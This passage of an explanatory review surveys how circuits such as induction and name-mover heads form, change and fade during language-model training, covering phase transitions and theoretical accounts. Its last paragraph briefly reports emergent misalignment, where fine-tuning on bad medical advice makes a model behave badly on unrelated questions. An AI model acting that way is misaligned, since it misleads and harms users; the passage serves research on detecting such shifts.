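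Modular addition also gives the network only two kinds of solution, an efficient one that is slow to learn and an inefficient one that is quick to learn. Varma and colleagues think that the jump depends on having nothing in between. Language requires spelling, grammar, facts and much else at once, so they expect its circuits to vary widely in learning speed and efficiency. Average improvement would then look smooth even if single skills arrived abruptly. Recent work on pretraining that Biderman and colleagues cite reports this pattern, with breakthroughs in particular skills that become visible only when researchers split the loss by type of example.

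Most of the differences between these small networks and large language models suggest that in-context learning is less likely to fade in the large models. Natural language has very many distinct items with a skewed distribution, and both properties slowed the decline in the 2023 experiments. Developers also commonly train with weight decay. Text is closer, too, to the condition that made the ability last in the 2025 experiments, because the second "Ada" in a passage is exactly the same token as the first. In 2023 Singh and colleagues had no evidence of the effect in large language models and lacked the resources to look for it. They were still concerned about training small models on far more data than usual, because their own networks had lost the ability only after training much longer than anyone had before.

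## Language models examined at many points of pretraining

Researchers who study language models have no complete formula to follow through training, so they run the same tests on many checkpoints from pretraining. They depend on developers to publish these checkpoints. The research group EleutherAI published 154 for each model in Pythia, a family of models in several sizes, and the Allen Institute for AI published checkpoints for its OLMo models.

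### Induction heads and the bump in the loss

The best-known early study of this kind came from the AI company Anthropic. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, examined 34 transformers over the course of training and ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times. They wanted to explain in-context learning, which they measured more broadly than Singh and colleagues later did. Words late in a passage are easier to predict than words near its beginning, because the model has more text to go on. They therefore defined an in-context learning score,

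$$\text{score} = L_{500} - L_{50}$$

where $L_{500}$ and $L_{50}$ are the model's average losses on the 500th and the 50th token of a passage. If the loss is 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, the score is −0.4, and a more negative score means that the extra text helps more. The two positions were a fairly arbitrary choice, but other positions led to the same conclusions.

To find induction heads, the team gave each model a sequence of random tokens twice in a row. A head qualified if it attended to the right earlier token and raised that token's logit. Because the tokens are random, knowledge of ordinary language does not help with this test.

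In models with more than one layer, these heads formed during a short period early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens according to Barez and colleagues. During the same period, the training loss showed a small bump and the in-context learning score improved sharply. Judged by that score, the models acquired most of their in-context learning ability then.

Induction heads and in-context learning could still have appeared together for some other reason, since other components may form at the same time. In small models, knocking out the induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning, and architectural changes that altered when the heads could form also altered when in-context learning improved. Olsson and colleagues considered the causal evidence strong for small models without MLP layers. For large models, they had only correlational evidence that induction heads account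 for most in-context learning, and they described their overall case as "preliminary and indirect".

### The name task over 300 billion tokens

The bump takes up only a small part of a training run. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through all 300 billion tokens of Pythia's pretraining. They traced circuits in models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and measured only task performance in larger models, up to 12 billion. After the first thousand steps, Pythia's checkpoints are 2.1 billion tokens apart.

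The team chose four simple tasks that even small models can learn. One was the name task (IOI). Another was the greater-than task, in which the model has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. The other two were choosing a pronoun that fits a name and choosing a verb that agrees with its subject ("The keys on the cabinet *are*"). At each checkpoint, they ranked the model's connections with EAP-IG, then searched for the smallest circuit that recovered at least 80% of the model's performance.

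All models except the smallest reached about the same performance on each task, and once they had learned a task they rarely got much worse at it. Beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn faster. On the name task, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned about as fast as the 160-million-parameter model.

To explain these curves, Tigges and colleagues scored every attention head in the circuits for four kinds of behaviour. Two of these, induction and name-moving, were familiar from earlier work. Successor heads raise the score of the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", and contribute to the greater-than task. Copy-suppression heads lower the score of a word that occurred earlier and that the model already strongly predicts. In GPT-2 small, these heads lower the score of the correct name. In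 Pythia they help, because both names already have high scores when these heads act, and the heads mostly lower the score of the name that occurs twice.

In most models, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens, close to the window from the 2022 study. Name-mover heads emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in performance on the name task. The timing was similar across model sizes. Tigges and colleagues connect this with a theory that models learn skills in order of how often the training data require them. Since all Pythia models were trained on the same data, the similar timing may be due more to that dataset than to how language models learn in general.

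After this early period, performance stayed level while the heads responsible for it changed. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Towards the end of training, the model's main successor head lost that behaviour just as a head in the last layer showed more of it. Tigges and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that self-repair helps keep performance level. In self-repair, some components compensate when others fail, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small.

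They did test whether the algorithm for the name task changed along with the heads. First they worked out the circuit at the end of training. It had much the same steps as the one in GPT-2 small, although the 160-million-parameter model had no duplicate-token heads. For each step, they then used path patching to calculate

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{effect of ablating the heads in question}}{\text{effect of ablating every component that could act at that step}}$$

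where the effect is the change in the logit difference between the two names. Suppose that ablating everything upstream of the name movers, along the routes that lead through them, lowers the logit difference by 2, and that ablating only the S-inhibition heads along those routes lowers it by 1.2. The S-inhibition heads then have a share of 60%.

At each checkpoint the team identified the heads again, by how they behaved and by whether ablating them hurt performance. The calculation therefore excluded any head that had stopped moving names and included its replacement. Once the circuit had formed, the shares were stable in all the models tested, from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, with no sudden change when individual heads changed. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the name-mover and copy-suppression heads.

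This is the best evidence from language models that an algorithm can outlast the components that run it, because it rests on causal tests at many checkpoints. But a share of 50 or 60% leaves much unexplained, and because the team designed the measures around the final circuit, the unexplained part could include a second method running alongside it. Tigges and colleagues also warn that the results may differ for harder tasks, which models can solve in more ways.

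Whole circuits changed as well. The team compared each circuit's components with those at earlier checkpoints, using the overlap measure and smoothing the result over time. Circuits fluctuated more in the two smallest models than in the larger ones. The pronoun circuit changed considerably even late in training. Overall, circuits became more similar to their final form as training went on, though not steadily.

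The number of components in a circuit sometimes remained stable and sometimes varied widely, with no clear pattern by task or model. Larger models tended to have larger circuits, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task. Some of the variation may come from the search for circuits. If two components are almost equally useful, a small change in their scores can decide which is in the smallest circuit that reaches 80%. The path-patching results are therefore better evidence about the mechanism than the lists of components are.

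### Early induction heads that fade

In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) studied attention heads and asked which early induction heads remain at the end of pretraining. The three models were Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, each with about a billion active parameters. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its parameters for each token. Xu reports ten checkpoints per model but lists only 26 in total.

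Xu screened every head at every checkpoint with 2,000 artificial sequences of 256 tokens. In each sequence, a random pair of tokens, A and B, appears among filler, and A appears again later. The head's induction selectivity is the attention it gives to B divided by a baseline for the other positions. For example, a head that places 40% of its attention on B and spreads the rest evenly over about 250 other tokens has a selectivity of about 165. Xu counted a head as part of the induction circuit if its selectivity was at least 50, which the head in this example would reach with about 17% of its attention on B.

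By this standard, each model had at least three induction heads early in training: Pythia by about 6 billion tokens, OLMo by 23 billion and OLMoE by 20 billion, its earliest published checkpoint. Some of the strongest heads later weakened. OLMoE's top two fell from scores of 165 and 156 to 3 and 1 by the end of training, and one in Pythia fell from 164 to around the threshold. Other heads became induction heads late, including one in OLMoE whose score rose from 25 to 165.

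| Model | Length of training (billion tokens) | Two thirds of final heads present by | All final heads present by | Overlap of first and final circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 300 | 6 | 80 | 0.33 |
| OLMo 1B | 3,048 | 10 | 3,048 | 0.33 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 5,117 | 41 | 1,677 | 0.29 |

Xu reports 100% recall of the final circuit but an overlap of only about a third. Recall is the share of the final circuit's heads that already pass the screen at an earlier checkpoint. Overlap is the number of heads that the early and final circuits share, divided by the number of different heads in the two combined. According to the paper's figures, Pythia at about 6 billion tokens had two of its three final heads and three others that later faded, so its recall was 2/3 and its overlap was 2/6. Recall reached 100% at 80 billion tokens, when the last of the final heads had passed the threshold. In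 OLMo, recall reached 100% only at the last checkpoint, where it is 100% by definition.

In OLMo, no induction head dropped out, and the overlap is low only because heads joined later. The evidence that strong induction heads fade therefore comes from Pythia and OLMoE. Each circuit has so few heads that adding or removing one changes the overlap a lot. The overlap ranged from 0.2 to 0.5 as the threshold varied from 30 to 100. Each model comes from a single training run, so other runs may lose different heads.

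### Faded heads that still matter

A head that loses its attention pattern may still contribute to the computation, so Xu ablated the faded heads as groups, both at the checkpoint where the circuit formed and at the end of training, and measured how often the model correctly predicted B. At the earlier checkpoint, ablating these heads lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points in Pythia and 10.3 in OLMoE. At the end, it made no real difference in Pythia but still lowered accuracy by 4 points in OLMoE.

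The difference depended on what the heads had become. All three faded heads in Pythia had become attention sinks, which give most of their attention to the first token regardless of the text. One faded head in OLMoE had also become a sink, and ablating it caused a drop of only 0.3 points. OLMoE's two strongest early heads had instead become duplicate-token heads. Such heads find the earlier occurrence of a token, which is a step in induction, so the two had taken on a different role in the same circuit. Ablating one of them still caused a drop of 3.1 points, although its induction selectivity had fallen from 156 to 1.

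Xu checked this explanation on another head in OLMoE, which was a duplicate-token head throughout and never scored above 1 for induction. Ablating it caused a drop of 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer. So the screen at 50 misses heads that are important for induction. The induction selectivity score was also a poor guide to which of the faded heads still mattered. The head that became a sink in OLMoE kept a score of 20 but contributed almost nothing, while the one that fell to 1 remained important.

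Both models must have become considerably worse at Xu's artificial induction test after the circuit formed, although the paper describes the induction capability as stable while the heads that implement it change. At the end of training, the models predicted B correctly only about 4 to 5% of the time. Ablation can lower accuracy by 10 points only if accuracy was at least 10% to begin with, so it must have been at least that high when the circuit formed. The models' use of induction on ordinary text may have declined less, but Xu did not test that at each checkpoint.

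The number of sinks grew from 7 to 63 in Pythia, from 11 to 202 in OLMo and from 4 to 176 in OLMoE, and no head that became a sink stopped being one. In the two OLMo models, half of all heads had become sinks only after 264 and 419 billion tokens of training, long after induction heads had formed. The turnover seems to affect heads with more specialised functions, though Xu found little of it outside induction in the two models without experts.

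### From induction to function vectors

Xu screened for six attention patterns, but a head can also change in a way that none of them would reveal. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that a prompt's examples illustrate. If a prompt lists several English words with their French translations, for example, these heads would carry a signal like "translate into French" to the end of the prompt. Adding that signal to a prompt without examples can make the model perform the task.

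They used 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To identify function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer illustrated a task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts for that task. The head's score is how much this raised the probability the model assigned to the right answer. To score heads for induction, they measured attention on repeated random sequences, much as Olsson and colleagues had done.

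In seven of the models, no head ranked in the top 2% for both induction score and function-vector score. In the remaining five, 5 to 15% of the induction heads were also function-vector heads. Function-vector heads in most models still had higher induction scores than 90 to 95% of all heads, so the two scores were related.

Across training checkpoints, induction heads appeared considerably earlier than function-vector heads. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction. They speculate that learning induction makes the more complex function-vector mechanism easier to learn, and that this mechanism then replaces induction because it works better. The order of events fits this idea but does not establish it, because heads in the middle layers may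 be well placed for both functions and learn the simpler one first. The two scores also measure different things, since the induction score describes where a head attends and the function-vector score describes what its output does.

The team also ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads and measured how well the models learned new tasks from ten examples. Removing induction heads seemed to do some harm, though less than removing function-vector heads. Because some of the removed heads scored high on both measures, the team also removed each kind while leaving the top heads of the other kind in place. Removing induction heads this way did no more harm than removing random heads in models with more than a billion parameters, while removing function-vector heads still did serious harm. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

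Most of the apparent disagreement with the 2022 study comes from how each team measured in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues used a score that compares the loss at the 500th and 50th tokens. On that score, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads in models of 345 million parameters and above, though the gap narrowed with size. The ability that jumped at the bump in the loss therefore differs somewhat from the ability to learn a task from a few examples. A researcher who tracked only induction scores would see the scores of some heads fall but miss that those heads had become important for something else.

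### Factual recall in OLMo-7B

The mechanisms described so far work on the model's input text. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) instead studied how OLMo-7B recalls stored facts. The model has 1,024 attention heads and was trained on about 2.7 trillion tokens. They tested 160 facts, such as the capital of Canada or the director of *The Godfather*, at 40 checkpoints up to 838 billion tokens and in the finished model. The model first reached 80% accuracy on the location facts after about 100 billion tokens, and on the facts about people's names after about 290 billion.

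Patching every connection at 40 checkpoints would have taken too much computation, so the team used information flow routes. This method works backwards from the model's output and, at each stage, keeps only the connections that contribute more than a set amount. It analyses the model's normal activity, so it does not trigger backup components as an ablation can. But without an ablation, it cannot show that the model depends on the components it finds.

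Hakimi and colleagues sorted the heads by how broadly they contributed. General heads contribute across the whole sentence, while entity heads contribute mainly to the subject and the answer. Relation-answer heads contribute to the answers for one type of fact, such as capitals, and fact-answer heads contribute to the answer for a single fact. They called the rest deactivated. Between the first checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, and the finished model, the number of active heads grew from 113 to 423, including an increase in general heads from 94 to 233 and in fact-answer heads from 11 to 99.

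General heads were the most stable, with a 95% chance of having the same role at the next checkpoint. Fact-answer heads had only a 48% chance of keeping their role, a 29% chance of being deactivated, and a 21% chance of becoming relation-answer heads. At these rates, a head stays a fact-answer head for about two checkpoints on average, or roughly 40 billion tokens. Deactivated heads often became active again. The 32 MLP layers changed roles less often than the heads did.

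The definition of a fact-answer head may account for much of this turnover. A head qualifies if it is in the circuit for more than 10% of an answer's tokens. If the answer has fewer than ten tokens, as names of people and places usually do, one token is enough. Because a head is counted as either in or out of the circuit for each token, a tiny change in its contribution can appear as the gain or loss of a specialised role. The team reports that other reasonable thresholds gave the same overall trends, but this does not show how many individual changes were real. They also note that the MLP layers may look stable partly because each contains many neurons and had to pass a much higher threshold of 90%.

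### Spacing and thresholds

In the same study, the fact-answer heads in the finished model have an overlap of only 0.2 with those at the previous checkpoint. The two checkpoints are almost 1.9 trillion tokens apart, more than twice the amount of training before the earlier one. The low overlap shows that these heads changed at some time during that gap, but it is little evidence of how fast they were changing near the end.

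Wide spacing between checkpoints also affects measurements of early training. In Xu's main results for Pythia, the strongest induction head has a selectivity of 4 at about 1 billion tokens and 172 at about 6 billion, with no measurement in between. The whole window identified in the 2022 study falls in this gap. In a separate check at about 2 billion tokens, the strongest head scored 125, so the formation date of 6 billion tokens is too late. For OLMoE, no checkpoint before 20 billion tokens is available, so any head that formed and faded before then would be missing from the data.

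The same check shows that the number of induction heads depends heavily on the threshold. Xu calculated selectivity for randomly chosen target positions in Pythia, and at every checkpoint 99% of the scores were below about 2. If every head above that level counts as taking part in induction, Pythia had 20 such heads at 2 billion tokens and between 33 and 43 at the later checkpoints measured. With a threshold of 50, Pythia ends with three heads, having lost others during training. A head that declines slowly from 60 to 40 disappears from the second count but not from the first. The collapse of OLMoE's leading heads from above 150 to 3 or less is too large to be explained by the choice of threshold, but the Pythia head that declined from 164 to roughly 50 still attends strongly to the right token.

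Some researchers avoid the question of which head is which by tracking features, which are directions in the model's activity that correspond to something recognisable. Barez and colleagues report from this work that features for single tokens and surface patterns form first, and more abstract ones later. After a feature's meaning has settled, its direction keeps drifting for some time before it stabilises, so a search for the old direction at a later checkpoint may miss a feature that still exists. These findings are not evidence that features disappear.

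Better checkpoint spacing and several thresholds would date changes more accurately but would not explain them. Ablating a head at one checkpoint does not show whether later heads could have formed without it, why it faded, or whether its mechanism was erased or is just unused. Pythia's three faded heads no longer contribute to induction, but Xu did not test whether a little more training would restore their old attention pattern.

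## What makes a change sudden, and how sudden changes are measured

Researchers use "phase transition" for several kinds of event in training. The term can refer to a jump in a score, such as accuracy on unseen sums when the modular-addition networks grokked, or to a structure forming inside the network within a short stretch of training, as induction heads did in language models. In physics, it means that a system of many parts changes its overall state when a condition such as temperature passes a critical value, as water does when it freezes. Barez and colleagues use the term for any qualitative shift, without assuming that behaviour and internal structure change together or that either changes discontinuously.

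These uses need different evidence. To show that a model's behaviour really jumped, researchers have to rule out that their scoring method produced the jump. To show that a structure formed suddenly, they need closely spaced checkpoints. To claim a transition in the physicist's sense, they also have to explain which quantity corresponds to temperature and why the state changes at one particular value of it.

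### Jumps that come from the score

Exact-match accuracy counts an answer as right only if every token in it is right. If a model produces each token correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets a ten-token answer right with probability $p^{10}$:

| Probability of each right token | Exact-match accuracy, ten tokens | Loss per token ($-\ln p$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.36 |
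| 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.02 |

The probability in the first column rises by 40% from top to bottom, while exact-match accuracy rises almost thirtyfold. A plot of only the middle column would show an ability appearing suddenly, although the model had been improving steadily.

Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) raised this objection against reports of "emergent abilities", which seemed to appear abruptly once models reached a certain size. They argued that the abruptness came from all-or-nothing metrics. Their argument concerned models of different sizes, but the same arithmetic applies to checkpoints of one model and to counts of heads above a threshold, such as the counts of induction heads in Pythia.

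Barez and colleagues accept that the choice of metric explains some reported cases, but not all, because some sharp changes also appear in continuous measures. The in-context learning score of Olsson and colleagues is a difference between two losses and has no threshold, yet it changed abruptly while induction heads formed. Chen and colleagues (2024) also found a sharp drop in the loss of models trained to fill in hidden words. Attention heads that follow grammatical relations emerged during the drop, and accuracy on a grammar test improved only afterwards. When the researchers suppressed this attention structure, the grammatical ability developed later.

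The grammar case is good evidence of a real change because a continuous measure, an internal structure and an intervention all support it. Some of the components may still have changed gradually. In controlled experiments on induction, many heads developed gradually and only their combined effect was sharp.

### Changes hidden in the average loss

Averaging the loss over all tokens can also hide a sudden change. Suppose a model suddenly learns a construction that matters for one token in a thousand, and its loss on those tokens falls by 2. The average loss falls by only 0.002, which is easy to miss among the normal fluctuations in a training curve. The bump that accompanies induction heads is unusual because it is large enough to see.

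One way to measure sudden changes is to follow individual tokens. Chang and colleagues (2024) recorded the learning curves of a million tokens of unseen text across five pretraining runs. Models learned frequent tokens earlier, and their predictions for these tokens varied less between runs. The loss on some tokens rose or fell suddenly at about the same point in every run, so chance events in a single run cannot explain these changes.

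Even the loss on one token can look smooth if two changes cancel out. Kangaslahti and colleagues address this with a method called POLCA, which they apply to language models in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025). A training step moves the weights in many directions at once. POLCA picks out a small set of directions in which most of the training takes place, and splits the change in each example's loss among them. In simplified form, the part of the change that belongs to direction $b$ is

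$$\Delta \ell_b(x) \approx (\nabla \ell(x)\cdot b)\,(\Delta\theta\cdot b)$$

where $\nabla \ell(x)$ is the sensitivity of the loss on example $x$ to the weights and $\Delta\theta$ is the step the weights took. If movement in one direction lowers an example's loss by 0.10 and movement in another raises it by 0.08, the ordinary curve falls by only 0.02. After splitting the losses, the method groups examples whose curves look alike.

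Many of the groups shared a grammatical construction. One contained places where the next word was "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence, and its loss along one direction dropped suddenly. For two other groups, the losses along the same direction moved in opposite ways. One group held noun phrases that rename the noun before them ("my brother, a doctor"), and the other held similar-looking phrases with a different function, such as items in a list. The drops in loss were generally larger than the matching rises, so the model improved overall. When the team instead grouped examples by their ordinary loss curves, they found breakthroughs only very early in training.

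These results show that a smooth loss curve is poor evidence of smooth learning. They are weaker evidence of new circuits, since a direction in weight space is not a mechanism. If the loss falls along one direction and rises by the same amount along another, the model's predictions may not change. To connect a POLCA group with a circuit, researchers would still have to find the components that changed at the same time and ablate them.

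### Learning one pattern at a time

One theory of sudden learning comes from deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by one table of weights after another. They can compute only what a single table could, but they learn differently, and researchers can solve the equations of their training exactly.

The simplest case has two weights, $u$ and $v$, whose product should equal a target $s$. The loss is $\frac{1}{2}(s-uv)^2$, and gradient descent changes $u$ at the rate $v(s-uv)$ and $v$ at the rate $u(s-uv)$. If both weights are zero, neither can move, because the gradient of each contains the other as a factor. This point is a saddle: the slope is zero there, but the loss falls if both weights grow together. A network that starts with tiny weights is close to the saddle and leaves it slowly. If $u$ and $v$ start out equal, their product $a = uv$ obeys

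$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a)$$

Growth is slow while $a$ is small, fast in the middle, and slow again near the target.

A larger linear network has many such products, one for each independent pattern that links inputs to outputs, and $s$ is the strength of the pattern in the data. With a starting value of 0.001, a pattern of strength 4 is half learned at about $t = 1.0$ and a pattern of strength 1 at about $t = 3.5$. The loss therefore falls in steps. The network learns the strongest pattern, stays near the next saddle while the remaining products are tiny, and then learns the next pattern. Theorists call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics. Smaller starting weights lengthen the time before each product rises but not the rise itself, so the change looks more abrupt.

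This explains how a long plateau and a quick drop can occur even though the learning rule and the data stay the same. It also resembles circuit formation. A previous-token head and an induction head are of little use for induction without each other, and each gets only a weak signal to improve while the other is undeveloped. Barez and colleagues compare the way interchangeable attention heads take on different roles to the way a network leaves a saddle, but they caution that nobody has fully established the connection in realistic transformers.

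### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, comes closer to the physicist's meaning. Many different settings of a network's weights compute the same function. Two networks with the same loss can therefore differ in how freely their weights can vary without raising the loss. The local learning coefficient (LLC), written $\lambda$, measures this freedom.

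To define it, take a minimum of the loss and consider all nearby weight settings whose loss is at most $\varepsilon$ higher. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume they fill. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the volume shrinks roughly as

$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

apart from a logarithmic factor. With one weight $w$ and the loss $w^2$, the allowed settings lie between $-\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. With the loss $w^4$, the valley has a flatter floor and $\lambda = 1/4$. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to $\lambda$. A low value therefore means that much of the network could vary without harm, and a high value means that the solution pins down more of the weights. In this sense, $\lambda$ is a measure of complexity.

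Nobody can compute the volume directly for millions of weights. Lau and colleagues (2025) estimate $\lambda$ by starting at a checkpoint, letting the weights wander at random nearby, and recording how much the loss rises on average:

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n}{\ln n}\left(\overline{L} - L(\theta^*)\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $L(\theta^*)$ is the loss at the checkpoint, and $\overline{L}$ is the average loss during the wandering, whose strength is set by $n$. With a million examples and an average rise in loss of 0.001, the estimate is about 72. The definition assumes that the checkpoint is at a minimum, which is usually untrue in the middle of training, so estimates made then are more useful for comparing checkpoints than as exact values.

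The theory yields phase transitions because, in Bayesian statistics, the preferred solution is the one with the lowest free energy, approximately

$$F = nL + \lambda \ln n$$

In an invented example, a simple solution has a loss of 0.10 and a $\lambda$ of 10, and a complex one has a loss of 0.05 and a $\lambda$ of 40. With 1,000 examples, the simple solution has the lower free energy (169 against 326). With 10,000 examples, the complex solution has the lower free energy (868 against 1,092). The switch happens at about 5,100 examples, even though each solution's loss and $\lambda$ stay the same.

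This is a transition in the strict sense, with the amount of data playing the role of temperature. But the theory describes an ideal Bayesian learner that weighs all solutions at once, whereas a network in training moves from one weight setting to the next and can get stuck. It predicts which solution should be favored, but not when a given run will reach it.

Hoogland and colleagues (2025) tracked the LLC through the training of small transformers. In a two-layer language model, they divided training into stages by the shape of the LLC curve. The model first learned which tokens commonly follow each other, then learned longer common sequences, then formed previous-token heads, and finally formed induction heads. George Wang and colleagues (2025) then estimated the LLC separately for each attention head of a two-layer model. According to Barez and colleagues, heads with the same function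 had similar curves. Heads with higher values tended to memorise a larger number of common token combinations, while those with lower values followed simple rules such as induction or bracket matching. Wang and colleagues also used the method to find a previously undescribed circuit for such combinations.

The LLC has an advantage over induction scores because researchers can use it without knowing in advance what to look for. Its main drawback is that estimating it for single heads takes so much computation that researchers have done so only in toy models.

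### The spectral-edge account

Two papers from 2026 try to predict which circuits survive. In *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, Xu (2026) tracks the path of the weights by collecting about ten recent weight updates at each point in training and calculating the main directions of movement and the strength of each. The directions usually fall into a strong group and a weak group, separated by a gap where the ratio between neighbouring strengths is largest. If the strengths are 20, 18, 6 and 5, the largest ratio is 18 to 6, so the gap comes after the second direction. In the models Xu studied, the gap came after the first, second or third direction.

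A wide gap keeps the strong directions steady from one window of updates to the next. If it closes, the weakest of the strong directions mixes with the strongest of the weak ones, and what the network was learning along it becomes unstable. On this account, phase transitions happen when a gap opens or closes. The central quantity compares how fast the network is changing with how well the gap protects it:

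$$\mathcal{A} = \frac{\lVert \dot K \rVert}{\eta\, g^2}$$

Here $K$ is the neural tangent kernel, a table of how strongly a training step on one example would change the output on another. $\lVert \dot K \rVert$ is how fast this table changes, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $g$ is the gap between the strong and weak directions of $K$. Halving the gap makes $\mathcal{A}$ four times as large. Circuits should persist when $\mathcal{A}$ is far below 1, change when it is around 1, and be lost when it is far above 1.

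The circuit nearest the gap should therefore disappear first, while those with wider gaps around them survive. Weight decay can also remove circuits if it shrinks them faster than the data restore them, which is how Xu explains the disappearance of memorising circuits in grokking. This explanation is close to the efficiency account of Varma and colleagues, but it is stated in terms of the geometry of the loss instead of the size of the weights.

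The main test used small transformers trained on modular arithmetic, balanced brackets, or turning commands into sequences of actions. All 24 runs with weight decay grokked, compared with one of 24 without it. Before grokking, the gap between the second and third directions shrank by an average factor of 33 to 43, depending on the task. The most suggestive result came from modular arithmetic, where the only run without weight decay whose gap shrank was also the only one that grokked. In the bracket and command tasks, however, the gap also shrank in the runs without weight decay, only more gradually. Earlier work had already shown that grokking in such networks depends on weight decay, so the difference in how many runs grokked adds little evidence that the gap itself matters.

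The evidence from language models is weaker. The gap and the validation loss (the loss on text held back from training) correlated at about 0.66 in two models with up to 124 million parameters. In one of them, the loss moved before the gap when Xu used windows of 10 updates, but after it with windows of 20.

Xu counts seven of eight predictions as confirmed and one as inconclusive. The rule about which circuits survive is not among the eight, and Xu calls it a heuristic. All eight tests are Xu's own, and none measures $\mathcal{A}$ or follows an identified circuit until it disappears. Xu's account of how circuits disappear therefore remains a hypothesis that nobody has yet tested on a circuit.

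### The nucleation-rate account

Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, compares a new circuit to a crystal forming in a cooled liquid. Molecules constantly line up by chance, but small clusters dissolve again, and a crystal grows only once a cluster is large enough. This process is called nucleation. A circuit is supposed to form in the same way, when its last missing parts fall into place together. The rate is

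$$J = N \times \nu \times \sigma(c) \times e^{-\beta K} - D$$

where $N$ is the number of places where the circuit could form, such as uncommitted attention heads, and $\nu$ is how often the network makes an attempt. The drive $\sigma(c)$ depends on the share $c$ of the data that calls for the circuit, and is zero below some minimum. $K$ is the number of parts that have to align, $\beta$ the cost of each, and $D$ the rate of destruction.

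The exponential follows from assuming that an incomplete circuit gives no benefit. Dong built a task where this is exactly true. The network must output whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even, and if it ignores even one of those positions, it does no better than chance. Circuits of three, four and five parts, each missing three parts, took 4,550, 6,225 and 5,412 steps to form. As the theory predicts, the time depended on the number of missing parts and not visibly on the total. However, the uncertainty is large, as every confidence interval includes the whole range from about 1,300 to 8,000 steps.

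Dong found and reported a flaw in an earlier task. The network had to add up the last $K$ tokens, but when two neighbouring tokens both followed this rule, the second could also be calculated from only two earlier tokens. For $K$ of 3 or more, the networks learned this shortcut instead, which was not apparent from the score alone. Dong therefore withdrew those results as measurements of the barrier.

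Dong ablated heads in Pythia language models shortly after a capability appeared. In 32 cases with at least two necessary heads, removing one left a median of 17% of the capability. If each head contributed a separate share of the capability, 50 to 83% should have remained. Much of this result follows from the selection, because Dong counts a head as necessary only if removing it destroys the capability. The result also describes how finished circuits work, and a circuit that needs all its heads could still have formed one head at a time.

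In five Pythia models, induction took about 1.24 times as long to appear as the previous-token head it relies on. Dong held this ratio fixed and used it to predict when induction appeared in six other models. All six predictions were within 25% of the true time, with a median error of 5%, and the ratio in OLMo-1B was almost the same. However, all six models had already finished training, and five were variants of the Pythia models trained on deduplicated data. The stable ratio is useful whether or not the nucleation theory is right. It is hardly a test of the exponential, since Dong's direct measurements cover only two to four parts, and a straight line fits that range as well.

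The training experiments are stronger because they change one thing at a time. Dong continued training small Pythia models on plain text mixed with repeated passages, which induction helps predict. In the 70-million-parameter model, induction appeared in none of the 12 runs where the share of repeated passages was 26% or less, but in four of five runs at 28%. When the share was too low, induction did not appear even with larger batches.

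If the model first trained on plain text alone for 600 steps, it needed about 1,100 steps to acquire induction instead of about 500. After 3,600 steps of plain text, it did not acquire induction in another 4,400 steps. The validation loss kept falling throughout, so it did not show that the model was losing the ability to learn induction. Resetting the weights that determine where heads attend restored this ability in all six runs, while resetting the weights that determine what they copy restored it in none. This is good causal evidence that the heads had become committed to other uses, though it is also consistent with other theories.

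Dong uses a weakest-link rule to predict which circuits disappear. A circuit that needs all its parts fails as soon as one part does, so circuits with long chains of parts should be hard to build and easy to break. Dong added random noise to the weights of trained models, and in 20 of 21 comparisons the composite circuit failed before the simpler part. In Pythia, previous-token heads withstood more than five times as much noise as induction heads. An induction circuit cannot work without its previous-token head, so the order of failure is almost guaranteed and only the size of the difference is informative.

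Random noise also differs from ordinary training, which changes weights in particular directions. Previous-token heads withstand noise better than second-layer heads, but when in-context learning faded in the small network of Singh and colleagues, the previous-token heads changed what they attended to while the second-layer heads kept copying labels.

Dong also asked whether anything in ordinary training acts as a temperature in the physicist's sense, which would have to perturb all weights equally, whatever their current values. None of six candidates, including the learning rate and the noise from using small batches, qualified. The comparison with crystals is therefore an analogy for the waiting times, and Dong had to add artificial noise to make it literal. As with the spectral-edge account, one author ran all the tests, and the paper reports no replication by another group.

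### Sudden changes after pretraining

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions as well. In 2025, Turner and colleagues fine-tuned small models to show this effect and found an abrupt change during fine-tuning in what the model had learned internally, with a corresponding change in its behaviour. This is relevant to circuits because fine-tuning starts from a network that already has working mechanisms and is usually much shorter than pretraining. A developer who tests a model only before and after fine-tuning would not know when the change happened.

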